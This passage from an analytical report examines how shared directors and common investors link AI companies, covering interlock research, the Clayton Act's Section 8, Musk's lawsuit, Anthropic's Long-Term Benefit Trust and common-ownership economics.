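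This criticism applies more to the maps than to the studies of poison pills and acquisitions, which measured what companies did but left open whether the ties caused it. Mizruchi's review became a standard reference, and *“What do interlocks do” revisited* (2020) analyses 718 later publications that cite it. According to Shi, most studies of interlocks since then have still been correlational.

### Retirements, deaths and changes in the law

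A better test uses ties that begin or end for reasons unrelated to the companies' plans, such as a director reaching mandatory retirement age. In 2023, 69 percent of S&P 500 companies required directors to retire at a set age, most commonly 70, 72 or 75. If a shared director makes two companies act alike, they should copy each other less after that director retires.

Shi tested this on US public companies from 1994 to 2023, leaving out finance and utilities. The test used pairs of companies that shared exactly one director, which made up more than 92 percent of all pairs that shared any. Shi used 72 as the cut-off age for everyone, whatever each company's rule was, because companies sometimes bend their own rules to keep someone. Boeing, for example, raised its age limit in 2021 so that its chief executive could stay.

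Shi examined eight decisions that boards control and found a clear effect on four of them. Sharing a director raised the likelihood that a company would copy the other's decision in a given quarter by:

- 0.27 percentage points for starting to pay a dividend
- 0.64 points for selling new shares
- 1.01 points for a large dividend increase
- 1.07 points for a forward stock split, which divides each share into several cheaper ones

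The estimates for the other four decisions were positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Three of these decisions (ending a dividend, cutting it sharply, and merging shares to lift a low price) are usually signs of trouble. The fourth, buying back shares, is not usually a sign of trouble, so the results do not prove that only welcome decisions spread.

A retirement also removes an experienced person from the board, which might itself change the board's decisions. Shi checked this by looking at periods after the tie had already ended, when a director passing 72 could no longer break it, and found no effect on copying. Supply relationships between the companies, common owners and hedge fund campaigns did not explain the results either.

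Shi also used a simpler method, comparing companies with ties to similar companies without them, and found smaller effects, such as 0.43 points for a large dividend increase. Homophily, the tendency of similar companies to form ties, would normally make the simpler estimate too large. Shi concludes that selection made it too small instead, but the two methods also cover different sets of companies, so bias may not explain the whole gap.

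In the simpler comparison, copying typically rose one or two quarters after the first company acted, and again after four or five. Boards often revisit such decisions once a year, which would explain the second rise. Decisions spread most effectively through long-serving directors who sat on few other boards, and less effectively through ties between senior executives and other companies. Companies copied about as much whether their own performance was good or bad, which suggests that some boards relied more on what their directors had seen elsewhere than on their own circumstances.

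Another test uses state laws, passed at different times, that made it harder for shareholders to sue directors. Foroughi and colleagues, in a published version of the work on similar governance, found that the governance changes that followed these laws also spread to companies that the laws did not cover but that shared directors with covered companies. A law in one state gives a company elsewhere no direct reason to change, so influence explains this spread more convincingly than homophily does.

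Sudden deaths and mergers can also end ties between boards, but researchers have mostly used them to measure what directors are worth. A company's share price falls on average when one of its independent directors dies unexpectedly. Companies also tend to perform better when a merger elsewhere eliminates another board seat held by one of their directors, perhaps because the director has more time. Although these findings show that individual directors matter, they don't establish that directors carry practices from one board to another.

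The clearest evidence concerns executives. Shue, in *Executive Networks and Firm Policies*, studied Harvard Business School students whom the school had assigned to sections at random, so students did not end up in the same section because they were alike. Years later, executives from the same section ran companies with more similar pay and acquisitions than executives from different sections of the same class. The similarity was more than twice as strong in the year after a reunion. Informal contact between executives can evidently influence companies that share no director.

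### A thinner network

Even if each tie works as it did in the 1980s, companies now have fewer of them. Chu and Davis counted more than 90 people who sat on at least five major US boards in 1974. By 2012, only one person sat on five S&P 500 boards. Such people keep the network connected because someone with n seats creates n(n − 1)/2 ties, which is one tie for two seats and 36 for nine.

Boards had valued well-connected directors when recruiting, but after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom in the early 2000s, they began to see them as overstretched. In 1997, a director with three or more board seats was 2.2 times as likely as a director with one seat to gain another. By 2009, such a director was only two thirds as likely. The average S&P 1500 company had ties to about seven others in 2000 and to five in 2010.

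Chu and Davis then simulated the spread of poison pills through the 1982 and 2010 networks. After 20 quarters, 62 percent of companies had adopted a pill on the 1982 network and 50 percent on the 2010 network. Halfway through, two thirds of the companies adopting on the 1982 network had ties to at least three earlier adopters, compared with a quarter on the 2010 network. Chu and Davis conclude that repeated exposure through shared directors can no longer explain how a practice spreads rapidly across large companies.

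The simulation assumes that a tie has the same effect as in Davis's study, so it shows how practices would spread through a sparser network and does not measure how they spread now. It is compatible with Shi's finding that single ties still had an effect in recent decades. An AI industry with a handful of leading developers might need far fewer ties than the S&P 500 for news to reach everyone.

### What to expect of a safety practice

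Research on interlocks now covers topics beyond finance. Sancheti and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and Sun on green innovation. But a company may profit from a cleaner product, so even that study is an imperfect guide to a safety practice that costs money, is public, and is hard for outsiders to verify. One such practice would be a promise to delay any model that fails a test for dangerous abilities.

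The cost of a safety practice should slow its spread. Haunschild's study of acquisitions shows that boards copy expensive decisions, but acquisitions promise growth, while a delay gives up revenue. Directors may also hurt their own careers by supporting something that shareholders dislike. *The Consequences to Directors for Deploying Poison Pills* (Johnson, Karpoff and Wittry, 2024) found that outside directors who adopted pills received fewer votes, lost seats more often at all their companies and became less likely to join new boards. If investors resent a safety practice as much, the directors most committed to it could lose the board seats through which they might spread it. This penalty should be weaker where shareholders have little say over who sits on the board.

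Because the practice is public, a company can copy its wording without any tie to a company that already uses it. A shared director should matter more for questions the published text doesn't answer, such as how much a delay cost and whether customers left. Poison pills were also public, and board ties still predicted which companies adopted them.

Because it is hard to check whether a company follows its own policy, shared directors could spread either compliance or evasion. A director who has seen a company hold back a model can assure another board that the promise is genuine, while one who has seen a company quietly ignore its policy can pass on the lesson that this is possible, much as directors apparently did with backdating. A board could also publish a policy and change nothing else, so counting published policies would overstate how far the practice had spread.

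Shi's results come from companies that mostly did not compete directly. Miles and colleagues cite evidence that links shared directors between competitors to higher prices and fewer new products. An AI company that released fewer models because it shared directors with a rival would look cautious to outsiders, even if nobody on its board had thought about safety.

Any single tie probably has a small effect. If a safety practice spread as readily as the stock splits in Shi's study, a shared director would raise the chance that a company copies it by about eight percentage points over two years. Ten such ties between AI companies would then produce, on average, less than one extra adoption. With so few companies, researchers could not statistically distinguish that effect from chance, so they would have to look for evidence of influence in board minutes, messages and testimony about particular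 decisions.

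## Shared directors among AI companies and the law against them

Section 8 of the Clayton Act, which Congress passed in 1914, bars one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations at the same time. The ban does not cover companies that don't compete, such as a bank and a steelmaker. Elon Musk accused Microsoft and OpenAI of breaking this law, but a court dismissed his claim without deciding whether they had. Most of the known ties between the leading AI companies' boards now involve people who left one company before taking a post at another, which Section 8 allows.

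### What Section 8 forbids

The law applies to competing companies if an agreement between them to stop competing would violate antitrust law. The *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025), which the US Department of Justice and the FTC filed in Musk's lawsuit, sets out the reasoning. A shared director gives rivals an opportunity to coordinate their decisions and exchange sensitive information. Congress therefore banned the position itself, in one court's words, "to nip in the bud incipient antitrust violations". The government doesn't have to prove that the companies coordinated or that a customer paid more.

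This is a problem for anyone who hopes that shared directors will spread caution. If one person sat on the boards of two AI companies and persuaded both to hold back new models until they had better safeguards, that would be coordination between competitors. The director's good intentions would not make it legal to hold both seats.

Section 8 exempts small companies and small overlaps. The statute fixes the percentages, and the Federal Trade Commission adjusts the dollar amounts each year for economic growth. *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 8 of the Clayton Act* (2026) gives the current amounts. "Competing sales" are a company's revenue from products that compete with the other company's.

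| Condition | Level in 2026 |
|---|---|
| The ban applies only if each company's capital, surplus and undivided profits exceed | $54,402,000 |
| It does not apply if either company's competing sales are below | $5,440,200 |
| It does not apply if either company's competing sales are below this share of its own total sales | 2% |
| It does not apply if each company's competing sales are below this share of its own total sales | 4% |

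These exemptions leave large gaps in the law's coverage of the AI industry. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sells almost nothing is exempt, however advanced its models are. A very large company can be exempt too, if its competing sales are less than 2 percent of its total sales. A company with total sales of $200 billion, roughly Microsoft's size in 2022, could sell almost $4 billion worth of competing AI products and still legally share a director with a start-up that sold nothing but AI.

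A director whose two seats were legal at the time of election also has a year to give one up if holding both becomes illegal, for instance because the companies start to compete.

When the government objects, the director usually resigns and the matter ends there. Private plaintiffs rarely sue because the statute doesn't provide for damages, according to the law firm BCLP's *Disconnecting Companies* (2025). The two agencies said in January 2025 that the government had ended or prevented interlocks involving at least two dozen companies in the previous few years. In one case, the Chinese technology company Tencent removed two directors from the board of the video game maker Epic Games in December 2024 and gave up its unilateral right to appoint directors or observers there.

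Enforcement continued after the administration changed in January 2025. That September, three people left the board of the care provider Sevita Health because they also sat on the board of another provider, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *FTC Announces Revised Thresholds for HSR Filings and Interlocking Directorates*.

### Observers, partnerships and agents

Section 8 names directors and officers, so it is unclear whether it covers board observers. The agencies argued that an observer may sometimes count as a director, because a company should not be able to enter a rival's boardroom by giving its representative a different title. But BCLP points out that the agencies relied on decades-old trial court decisions, which other judges are free to reject.

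The law also refers only to "corporations". It covers private corporations as well as publicly traded ones, but many private businesses are partnerships or limited liability companies. OpenAI's commercial arm was a limited liability company until October 2025. The Federal Trade Commission has long argued that it can still act in such cases under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair methods of competition. When the commission repeated a version of this argument in Musk's case, its incoming chair, Andrew Ferguson, wrote that he would have left it out and that it did not necessarily describe the law correctly. Another commissioner, Melissa Holyoak, joined his concurrence.

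The most important open question for AI is whether an investment firm can break the law by sending different people to two rivals' boards, since no individual then holds both seats. The agencies argue that the firm itself can hold them, because antitrust law treats a company as a "person" that can serve through its agents. They cite a 1962 Supreme Court case about another law. In that case, the court said the investment bank Lehman Brothers would count as a director of an oil company if it had deputised one of its partners to do a director's work for the bank rather than for himself.

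Whether a director serves as a firm's agent depends on the facts of each case. Evidence might include who chose him, whether he reported back to the firm, and whether his colleagues there told him how to vote. Few outsiders can see any of this. A firm could also satisfy the rule by keeping its two partners from discussing their boards, which would remove most of the influence that an investor-level interlock might have.

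### Hoffman, Templeton and Musk's lawsuit

Reid Hoffman sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for five or six years, until March 2023. The agencies' summary of Musk's complaint dates the overlap from March 2017, while the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) dates Hoffman's arrival on OpenAI's board to March 2018. In the last year of the overlap, he also had a stake in Inflection.

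Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board in November 2023, eight months after Hoffman left. Deannah Templeton, a Microsoft vice president responsible for partnerships and operations in its technology and research division, took the seat. Microsoft gave it up in July 2024, after antitrust regulators had begun to look into it, according to Musk's complaint.

Musk helped found OpenAI, left it in February 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in March 2023. He sued OpenAI in this court in August 2024. In November he added the interlock claim and named Hoffman, Templeton and Microsoft as additional defendants. He asked the court to forbid further interlocks between Microsoft and OpenAI, and to stop the companies from benefiting from sensitive information they might already have exchanged.

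Hoffman's two seats may never have been illegal. For most of the time he held both, OpenAI was a research organisation that earned little, and Microsoft was its partner and supplier. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, less than four months before he resigned. If the companies became serious competitors only after its release, he left well within the year the law allows for stepping down. Musk could have answered that OpenAI had been selling access to its models since 2020.

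The claim about Templeton faced other obstacles. She had no vote on OpenAI's board. The statute also counts people as officers only if their company's board elected or chose them, and Microsoft's board may not have done so for Templeton, a vice president. Musk's best argument was probably that Microsoft itself sat on OpenAI's board, with Templeton as its agent.

OpenAI and the other defendants replied that there was nothing left to decide, since both people had left. The agencies disagreed in their statement of January 10, 2025, although they took no position on the facts. They relied on a 1981 case in which an appeals court let the government's complaint continue even though the director had resigned and sworn not to take such seats again. They argued that a company that had broken the law once might do so again with another director. The harm might also outlast the interlock, because rivals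 that had exchanged secrets would still have them after the director left.

Until then, the agencies had generally accepted a resignation as resolving the matter. BCLP notes that the agencies cited no case for the argument about retained secrets. How much that argument matters in practice would also depend on what the companies had exchanged. A method for training or testing models may remain useful to a rival for years, while a model's release date is of no use once the model is out.

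Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the interlock claim on March 4, 2025. She reasoned that if a director resigns in the middle of a lawsuit, the defendant has to show that the violation will not recur, but if the director left before the claim was filed, the plaintiff first has to show that harm is continuing or about to occur. Templeton had been gone for four months when Musk added his claim, and Hoffman for more than a year and a half. To show that the interlock might return, Musk's side offered interviews in which Hoffman seemed unhappy about having left, but the judge did not think this was enough.

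The ruling therefore did not settle whether Microsoft and OpenAI were legally competitors, whether an observer counts as a director, or whether a claim can continue after a director leaves because the director still knows secrets. But it makes private lawsuits harder, because a rival has to discover an interlock and sue before the director leaves, and the company can respond by asking the director to leave.

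The case also revealed little about how either person used their access. The order describes no message, vote or meeting through which Hoffman or Templeton carried a safety practice from one company to the other, nor does it describe either of them passing on commercial secrets.

### The Andreessen Horowitz inquiry

Another case may settle whether the law applies when two people from one investor sit on the boards of competing companies. In August 2026, Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Justice Department was investigating whether partners at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz improperly sat on the boards of competing AI companies. The inquiry was then almost a year old. *The DOJ is investigating Andreessen Horowitz over competing board seats* (Stan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's report.

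It focuses on Databricks and Fivetran, which both sell software that helps businesses collect, organise and analyse data. Ben Horowitz, a co-founder of the investment firm, is a director of Databricks, and his partner Martin Casado is a director of Fivetran. Casado also sat on the board of dbt Labs, which Fivetran bought in June 2026. The Justice Department approved that purchase without conditions after months of review. It opened the inquiry into the board seats around the same time as the review and continued it after the purchase closed.

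The department had made no final decision by August and could still drop the matter. To win in court, it would have to show that Databricks and Fivetran compete. Because no individual sits on both boards, it would also have to show that Andreessen Horowitz itself serves on both through its partners.

Neither company is a leading developer of AI models, so the inquiry matters to OpenAI and Anthropic mainly as a precedent. It could affect venture capital considerably. Miles and colleagues found that about one in six well-documented software companies had an investor-level interlock with a competitor. If the government won, many venture capital firms would have to give up board seats or stop investing in companies that might become rivals. Their partners could still talk to the founders of competing companies, because Section 8 doesn't restrict conversations outside the boardroom.

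### Who links the boards now

As of December 2026, nobody on Anthropic's board is known to hold a seat at another leading AI developer. Several leaders of these companies came from a competitor, but everyone in this table held their roles at the two companies one after the other.

| Person | Current position | Earlier post |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Director of the OpenAI Foundation and observer on OpenAI's commercial board | Trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, 2023 to 2024 |
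| Reed Hastings | Lead independent director of Anthropic | Director of Microsoft, 2007 to 2012, and of Facebook, 2011 to 2019 |
| Chris Liddell | Director of Anthropic | Chief financial officer of Microsoft, 2005 to 2009 |
| Dario and Daniela Amodei | Directors and top executives of Anthropic | Employees of OpenAI until 2020 |
| Elon Musk | Controls SpaceX, which owns xAI | Co-founder of OpenAI, which he left in 2018 |

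Some of these ties ended too early to be a source of much information about AI safety. Liddell left Microsoft more than a decade before ChatGPT, and Hastings left Facebook's board six years before he joined Anthropic's. Neither could have brought Anthropic a rival's current plans or rules for releasing dangerous models, though they may still have useful contacts, and they have seen how large technology companies handle investors and regulators.

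When a person serves at one company and later at another, the tie can also intensify competition. Musk, for example, left OpenAI, founded a direct competitor and then sued his former colleagues.

Christiano's tie is the most recent and the most relevant to safety. From 2017 to 2021 he led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and in 2023 became one of the five founding trustees of Anthropic's trust. He left in 2024 for the government's AI Safety Institute (later the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), where he worked on evaluating leading companies' models.

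The OpenAI Foundation made him a director and a member of its Safety and Security Committee in September 2026. He is a non-voting observer on the commercial company's board, according to the Foundation's announcement, though Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was joining that board. He remains a senior technical adviser at the government centre, where he recuses himself from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

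The recusals should keep Christiano from learning OpenAI's competitors' latest test results through his government work, or from using that work to help OpenAI. But he still has what he learned from seeing Anthropic's trust from the inside during its first year and from seeing how government testers examine dangerous abilities. He can use that experience to judge safety cases at OpenAI without disclosing any secrets.

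If the committee now becomes more cautious, it will be hard to tell how much of the change came from Anthropic. Christiano was working on alignment before Anthropic existed. The Foundation wrote that it wanted people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions", and it may have chosen him because it had already decided to be stricter. The same recruitment problem complicates studies of other companies' boards.

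Vas Narasimhan, one of Anthropic's directors, is also chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Section 8 forbids this only if the companies compete. Anthropic has since opened a life sciences laboratory. If it ever sold drugs in competition with Novartis, and the sales were large enough, Narasimhan would have a year to choose between the two positions.

### A year of departures

The people who oversee Anthropic changed repeatedly in 2026.

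| Month | Change |
|---|---|
| January | Founding trustees Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson leave the trust, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joins it |
| February | The trust gains the right to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors |
| May | Jay Kreps, a director elected by the trust, resigns |
| July | Ben Bernanke joins the trust |
| August | Cuéllar leaves the trust to become an Anthropic executive |
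| October | Christopher Stubbs joins the trust |

Narasimhan's appointment gave the directors chosen by the trust a board majority for the first time. Anthropic announced this as a milestone, but the majority ended when Kreps resigned in May. loops guesses that Kreps had a conflict of interest.

The trustees are supposed to be independent of Anthropic's management, but Cuéllar joined it after seven months as a trustee. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that he became the company's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing indicates that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee, but future trustees now know that such a job is possible, which could make some less willing to oppose the executives who might hire them.

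Of the five founding trustees, only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, remains. Those who left took their inside knowledge of the trust to other organisations, including OpenAI. Their departures also left the trust with little experience. By the time of the share sale, two of its four members had served for less than five months.

### What directors and trustees have changed

The trust's clearest achievement is its appointments to the board. When Bahl and Robinson left, Shah credited them with helping to appoint Kreps and Hastings, according to Anthropic (2026). The trustees also advise the board and management on important decisions, especially those involving AI risks, but the public doesn't learn of this advice unless someone describes it.

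The trustees' strongest claim to some credit for restraint would be the decision to hold back Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. Anthropic at first judged the model too dangerous for general release, and released a public model of the same class in June 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). But in their letter to investors, the founders seem to describe the decision as their own.

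The trustees may have encouraged the limited release, since advising on such risks is part of their job. But when Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment a month after the public release, it described the trust's advisory role only in general terms and didn't mention Mythos. Without minutes or a trustee's account, outsiders can't tell whether the trustees pressed for the limited release, approved of it or simply heard about it. The founders might well have made the same choice without them.

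The trustees do have one public outlet, the commentary that closes Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a planned annual series. A trustee who objected to a model's release could say so there, although the model might have been in use for months by the time the report came out.

OpenAI's committee has more explicit powers, but outsiders may not learn how it uses them. Ellen Aprill, the nonprofit law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, said it was hard to know how well such companies are governed because they don't have to disclose much. For example, a committee could send a model back for more tests, and customers would notice only that it was released a few weeks later than expected.

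### Governance skill and AI safety expertise

Critics of the trust have two main complaints, about its power and its members. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that the trust exists to act against people with enormous financial incentives, and that it could easily prove too weak to do so. The unexplained vacancies on the board make this concern more plausible, because even a determined trust gets no vote from an empty seat.

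The second complaint is that the trust and its directors know a lot about running institutions and little about the dangers of AI. Anthropic's descriptions of the trustees have come to put less emphasis on AI expertise. In 2023 its outside lawyers, writing for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, called the trustees "experts in AI and ethics", and Anthropic listed AI safety first among their fields. In July 2026 it wrote that trustees had expertise "across a wide range of areas", and the fields it listed were global health, national security, law, policy and economics. Christiano was the founding trustee with the strongest background in technical safety research, and now oversees safety at OpenAI.

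The trust has given a reason for each choice. Anthropic said at the time that Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security research institute, joined because AI increasingly affects security and competition between countries. Cuéllar brought experience of law and government, and had helped lead a California working group on advanced AI models. Bernanke, who led the US central bank through the 2008 financial crisis, will advise on AI's effects on the economy. Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, uses AI in his research and has written about the difficulty of reproducing results when models give different answers to the same question.

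These reasons make sense if the trust's main job is to choose directors and judge whether the executives deserve confidence. Bernanke has made important decisions with poor information and under political pressure, which few AI researchers have done. Well-known trustees with careers elsewhere may also find it easier to resign in protest than people who depend on the AI industry for grants or jobs.

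The argument is weaker for the board's safety and risk committee. According to KSL, its members in October were Narasimhan, whose career was in medicine, and Liddell, whose career was in finance and government. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning, chairs OpenAI's equivalent committee, which also includes Christiano. If engineers report that a model has passed a test for dangerous abilities, Christiano can ask whether the test would have caught a model that was hiding them. Narasimhan and Liddell would probably need an outside expert to suggest that question.

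Narasimhan knows an industry in which companies can't sell a product until they have shown that it is safe. He has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines, which Anthropic gave as a reason for appointing him. He might therefore be stricter about releases than a director from another AI developer. But while drug companies and regulators largely agree on how to run a clinical trial and what counts as a failure, AI companies have no such agreement about their own tests. A director without technical training has to rely on the staff who designed the tests, and they work for the executives whom the board is supposed to oversee.

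## Investors with stakes in rival AI companies

No director of Anthropic is publicly known to sit on OpenAI's board, but at least 95 investors own shares in both companies. That count comes from PitchBook, the data firm whose records Miles and colleagues used, and was reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story. The shared investors, who include the venture capital firms Sequoia Capital and Founders Fund, make up about 41 percent of OpenAI's roughly 230 investors and 32 percent of Anthropic's roughly 300.

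The tally counts investors but not the size of their stakes. It also includes some who bought their shares from employees or earlier backers and may never have dealt with either company. It is good evidence that holding stakes in both rivals has become common, but it doesn't show how many of the 95 investors could reach a chief executive directly.

### How venture firms came to back rivals

Venture capital firms used to back one company in each new field. A firm would buy a large stake, take a board seat and advise the founders. Accel Partners owned 11.4 percent of Facebook when it went public, and Benchmark owned 11 percent of Uber. An investor that close to a start-up sees its plans, so funding a direct competitor looked like a conflict of interest.

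One of Anthropic's investors said more than 20 venture firms had turned the company down. Its first money came from people in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good. Around 2023, Dario Amodei pitched the company to Guy Oseary, a Hollywood talent manager whose firm, Sound Ventures, had already invested in OpenAI. Sound Ventures got permission from both Amodei and Sam Altman before it invested in Anthropic.

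The companies then needed more money than a few loyal firms could supply. Facebook raised $2.4 billion before it went public and Uber about $20 billion, while The Philadelphia Inquirer puts the totals at more than $130 billion for Anthropic and $180 billion for OpenAI. Sequoia, which first backed OpenAI in 2021, invested in Elon Musk's xAI in 2024. Mascarenhas's *More VC Firms Are Investing in AI Rivals* compared backing rival companies to buying an index fund. Bloomberg's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026) reported that by February 2026 Sequoia and Altimeter Capital were preparing to invest in Anthropic, although Altimeter had called OpenAI its biggest bet ever.

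Ethan Choi, a partner at Khosla Ventures, told the Los Angeles Times that "some VC firms have lowered the bar for conflicts". Khosla had backed OpenAI, so Choi had a reason to disapprove of investors who funded both OpenAI and its competitor. But the conflict may be smaller than under the old custom. An investor with 11 percent of a company and a board seat can learn a great deal and press hard for what it wants, whereas most of Anthropic's 300 investors have neither a large stake nor a seat.

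### OpenAI's attempt to keep its investors

OpenAI tried to revive the old custom in October 2024. While raising $6.6 billion, it asked investors not to fund five companies (Hu, Tong and Cai, 2024, *OpenAI asks investors to avoid five AI startups including Sutskever's SSI*). Three of them, Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence, develop their own models. The other two, Perplexity and Glean, sell search tools, which suggests OpenAI was thinking about customers at least as much as the race to build stronger models.

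The request was not legally binding, and it exempted existing investments. A person with direct knowledge of the request told The Information that investors faced no penalty for ignoring it. An investor who had put a large sum into the round said that OpenAI's objection alone wouldn't stop them from funding a rival.

Musk, who owned one of the five companies, accused OpenAI and Microsoft in his lawsuit of trying to eliminate competitors such as xAI by extracting promises from investors, according to Fortune (2025). Altman denied under oath that OpenAI had barred its investors from funding rivals. He said OpenAI had told investors with continuing access to its confidential information that they would lose that access if they made more than a passive investment in a competitor, TechCrunch reported in January 2026.

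If OpenAI enforces that rule, a shared investor has less to pass on to a rival, whether reassuring news that OpenAI has held back a model or alarming news of its progress. The investor can still learn a good deal from conversation.

### How much a shared owner's other holdings count

In *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*, O'Brien and Salop (2000) give a formula for how much common ownership should change a company's decisions. They assume that a company's managers serve its owners, and that an owner with shares in two rivals cares about the profits of both.

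Call the companies A and B. For each owner i, let cᵢ be the owner's share of control over A, aᵢ the share of A's profits and bᵢ the share of B's profits. A's managers then try to make this sum as large as possible:

Σᵢ cᵢ × (aᵢ × profit of A + bᵢ × profit of B)

Dividing the sum by Σᵢ cᵢaᵢ doesn't change which decision is best, and it leaves a simpler goal, the profit of A plus k times the profit of B, where

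k = Σᵢ cᵢbᵢ / Σᵢ cᵢaᵢ

If k is 0, A ignores B's profit. If k is 1, A gives B's profit the same weight as its own, as if the two had merged.

Suppose a founder owns 60 percent of A, and a fund owns the other 40 percent along with 40 percent of B. If control is proportional to ownership, the top of the fraction is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16, and the bottom is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52. So k is about 0.31, and a dollar of profit that A takes from B is worth 69 cents to A's owners as a group. If the founder has all the control, k falls to 0, even though the fund owns as much as before.

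| Founder's control of A | Fund's control of A | k | Loss to B that would stop A from earning an extra $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | No loss is large enough |
| 75% | 25% | 0.18 | More than $5.50 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.31 | More than $3.25 |
| 0% | 100% | 1 | More than $1 |

The formula gives strange answers when ownership is widely spread. Suppose a fund owns 5 percent of A and 5 percent of B, and a million small shareholders own the rest of A and nothing of B. Each small shareholder has almost no control, so the squares of their stakes add up to almost nothing, and k comes out close to 1. This means A would value B's profits almost as much as its own, even though the fund owns only 5 percent of A. Many economists find this hard to believe, because a manager who neglected the owners of the other 95 percent would risk a revolt or a takeover.

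Anthropic's structure instead lowers k, because the special share it gave its founders carries votes but no claim on profits. If the founders owned 10 percent of the company's ordinary stock, one fund owned 5 percent of both Anthropic and OpenAI, and small shareholders owned the rest, k would be 0.2 with one vote per share. Giving the special share 50.1 percent of the vote would cut k to about 0.02. Partners such as Amazon and Google would not raise k, because their stock carries no votes.

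The Long-Term Benefit Trust has no claim on profits either, so it adds 0 to both the top and the bottom of the fraction. If the trust alone controlled the company, k would be 0 divided by 0, which is undefined, because the formula describes companies that managers run for their owners' profit. It also fits OpenAI poorly, since outside investors appoint none of its directors.

In theory, then, shared investors should barely affect either company. They have had more leverage when the companies needed money, since a start-up that has to raise tens of billions of dollars every year can't easily offend its investors. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its share sale and another $26 billion privately, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), so it can now risk disappointing its investors for a while.

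### Why a shared owner might want a slower, faster or safer race

Even a shared investor with real influence might not use it to slow the race. If k is positive, A takes B's interests into account, but whether A then spends less or more depends on how its spending affects B.

Suppose that A could spend $10 billion on chips and earn $12 billion from customers it wins from B. If A considered only its own profit, it would make $2 billion and go ahead. With a k of 0.31, A also counts 31% of B's $12 billion loss as a cost. That is about $3.7 billion, more than the $2 billion profit, so A would not buy the chips. An investor in both companies has good reason to dislike this rivalry because they fund both sides. They would gain if both companies trained new models less often, but customers might then get worse products at higher prices.

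Now suppose that A could spend $10 billion on research that earns it only $9 billion, but that B would learn enough from the results to earn another $5 billion. If A considered only its own profit, it would refuse, because it would lose $1 billion. With the same k, A values B's gain at about $1.5 billion and goes ahead. *Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy* (López and Vives, 2019) shows that shared ownership can raise research spending when enough of the knowledge leaks to rivals. AI researchers change jobs often and companies copy each other's methods quickly, so a shared investor could reasonably want every developer to spend more. An investor may also want to keep all of them well funded simply because it can't tell which one will win.

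The third possibility involves companies outside AI. Suppose releasing a model early would earn A $2 billion but carry a 1 percent chance of a cyberattack costing other listed companies $500 billion, an expected loss of $5 billion. A fund that owns 4 percent of A and nothing else expects to gain $80 million from the release. A fund that owns 4 percent of every listed company expects the same gain but also expects to lose $200 million on its other shares, so it should want A to wait.

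This is the strongest reason to expect caution from shared owners, but it applies mainly to pension funds and index funds, which invest across the economy. Venture capital funds own mostly start-ups and usually have to return their investors' money after about ten years. Even a broad fund might prefer speed if it expects AI to raise profits at the banks, hospitals and factories it also owns. A delay that prevents an accident also postpones those profits, and nobody has a good estimate of how much the fund would lose from either the accident or the delay.

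### The dispute over airlines

Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018) started most of the modern debate with *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*. They studied US airlines from 2001 to 2014, when the same large fund managers were among the biggest shareholders of several competing carriers. They compared each route over time and found that fares rose when common ownership increased. Fares on the average route were 3 to 7 percent higher than they would have been with separate owners.

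Fund managers might buy airline shares because they expect fares to rise, which would produce the same pattern. To address this, the researchers studied BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays Global Investors, another fund manager. The purchase combined the two firms' airline holdings for reasons that had little to do with airlines, and fares still rose more on the routes it affected most.

Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) reanalysed the airline data and concluded that common ownership does not have anticompetitive effects in the airline industry. Their main objection is to how the earlier study measured common ownership on a route. For each pair of airlines, the measure multiplies their market shares by a weight based on how much their ownership overlaps, so it can change when passengers switch airlines, even if no investor buys or sells a share.

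For example, if two airlines each carry half of a route's passengers and k is 0.3, the score is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.15. If one of them grows to 80 percent of the passengers, the score falls to 0.096, even though the owners are the same. Market shares also depend on fares, so the score is partly a result of the fares it is supposed to explain. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone separated market shares from ownership and control, and found that the link with fares came from market shares and not from ownership and control.

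Studies of other industries haven't settled whether shared investors weaken competition. Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson calculated in *Common Ownership in America* (2021) how much weight a company would give a rival's profits, relative to its own, if its managers acted in the interests of shareholders who own both. The average weight, k, among large US companies rose from about 0.2 in 1980 to almost 0.7 in 2017. If managers had acted this way, competition between those companies should have nearly collapsed. When the same economists tested the theory on breakfast cereal, prices fitted better with companies maximizing only their own profits.

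Critics also ask how a fund manager with thousands of holdings would tell an airline what to charge. *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives* (Antón, Ederer, Giné and Schmalz, 2023) offers an answer. It found that executives' pay depends less on their own company's performance where common ownership is higher. Shareholders may not have to instruct anyone if they reward executives less for competing hard. This explanation fits the leading AI companies poorly, because their founders and staff own a lot of stock in their own company and become rich if it beats the others.

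### Start-ups with the same investor

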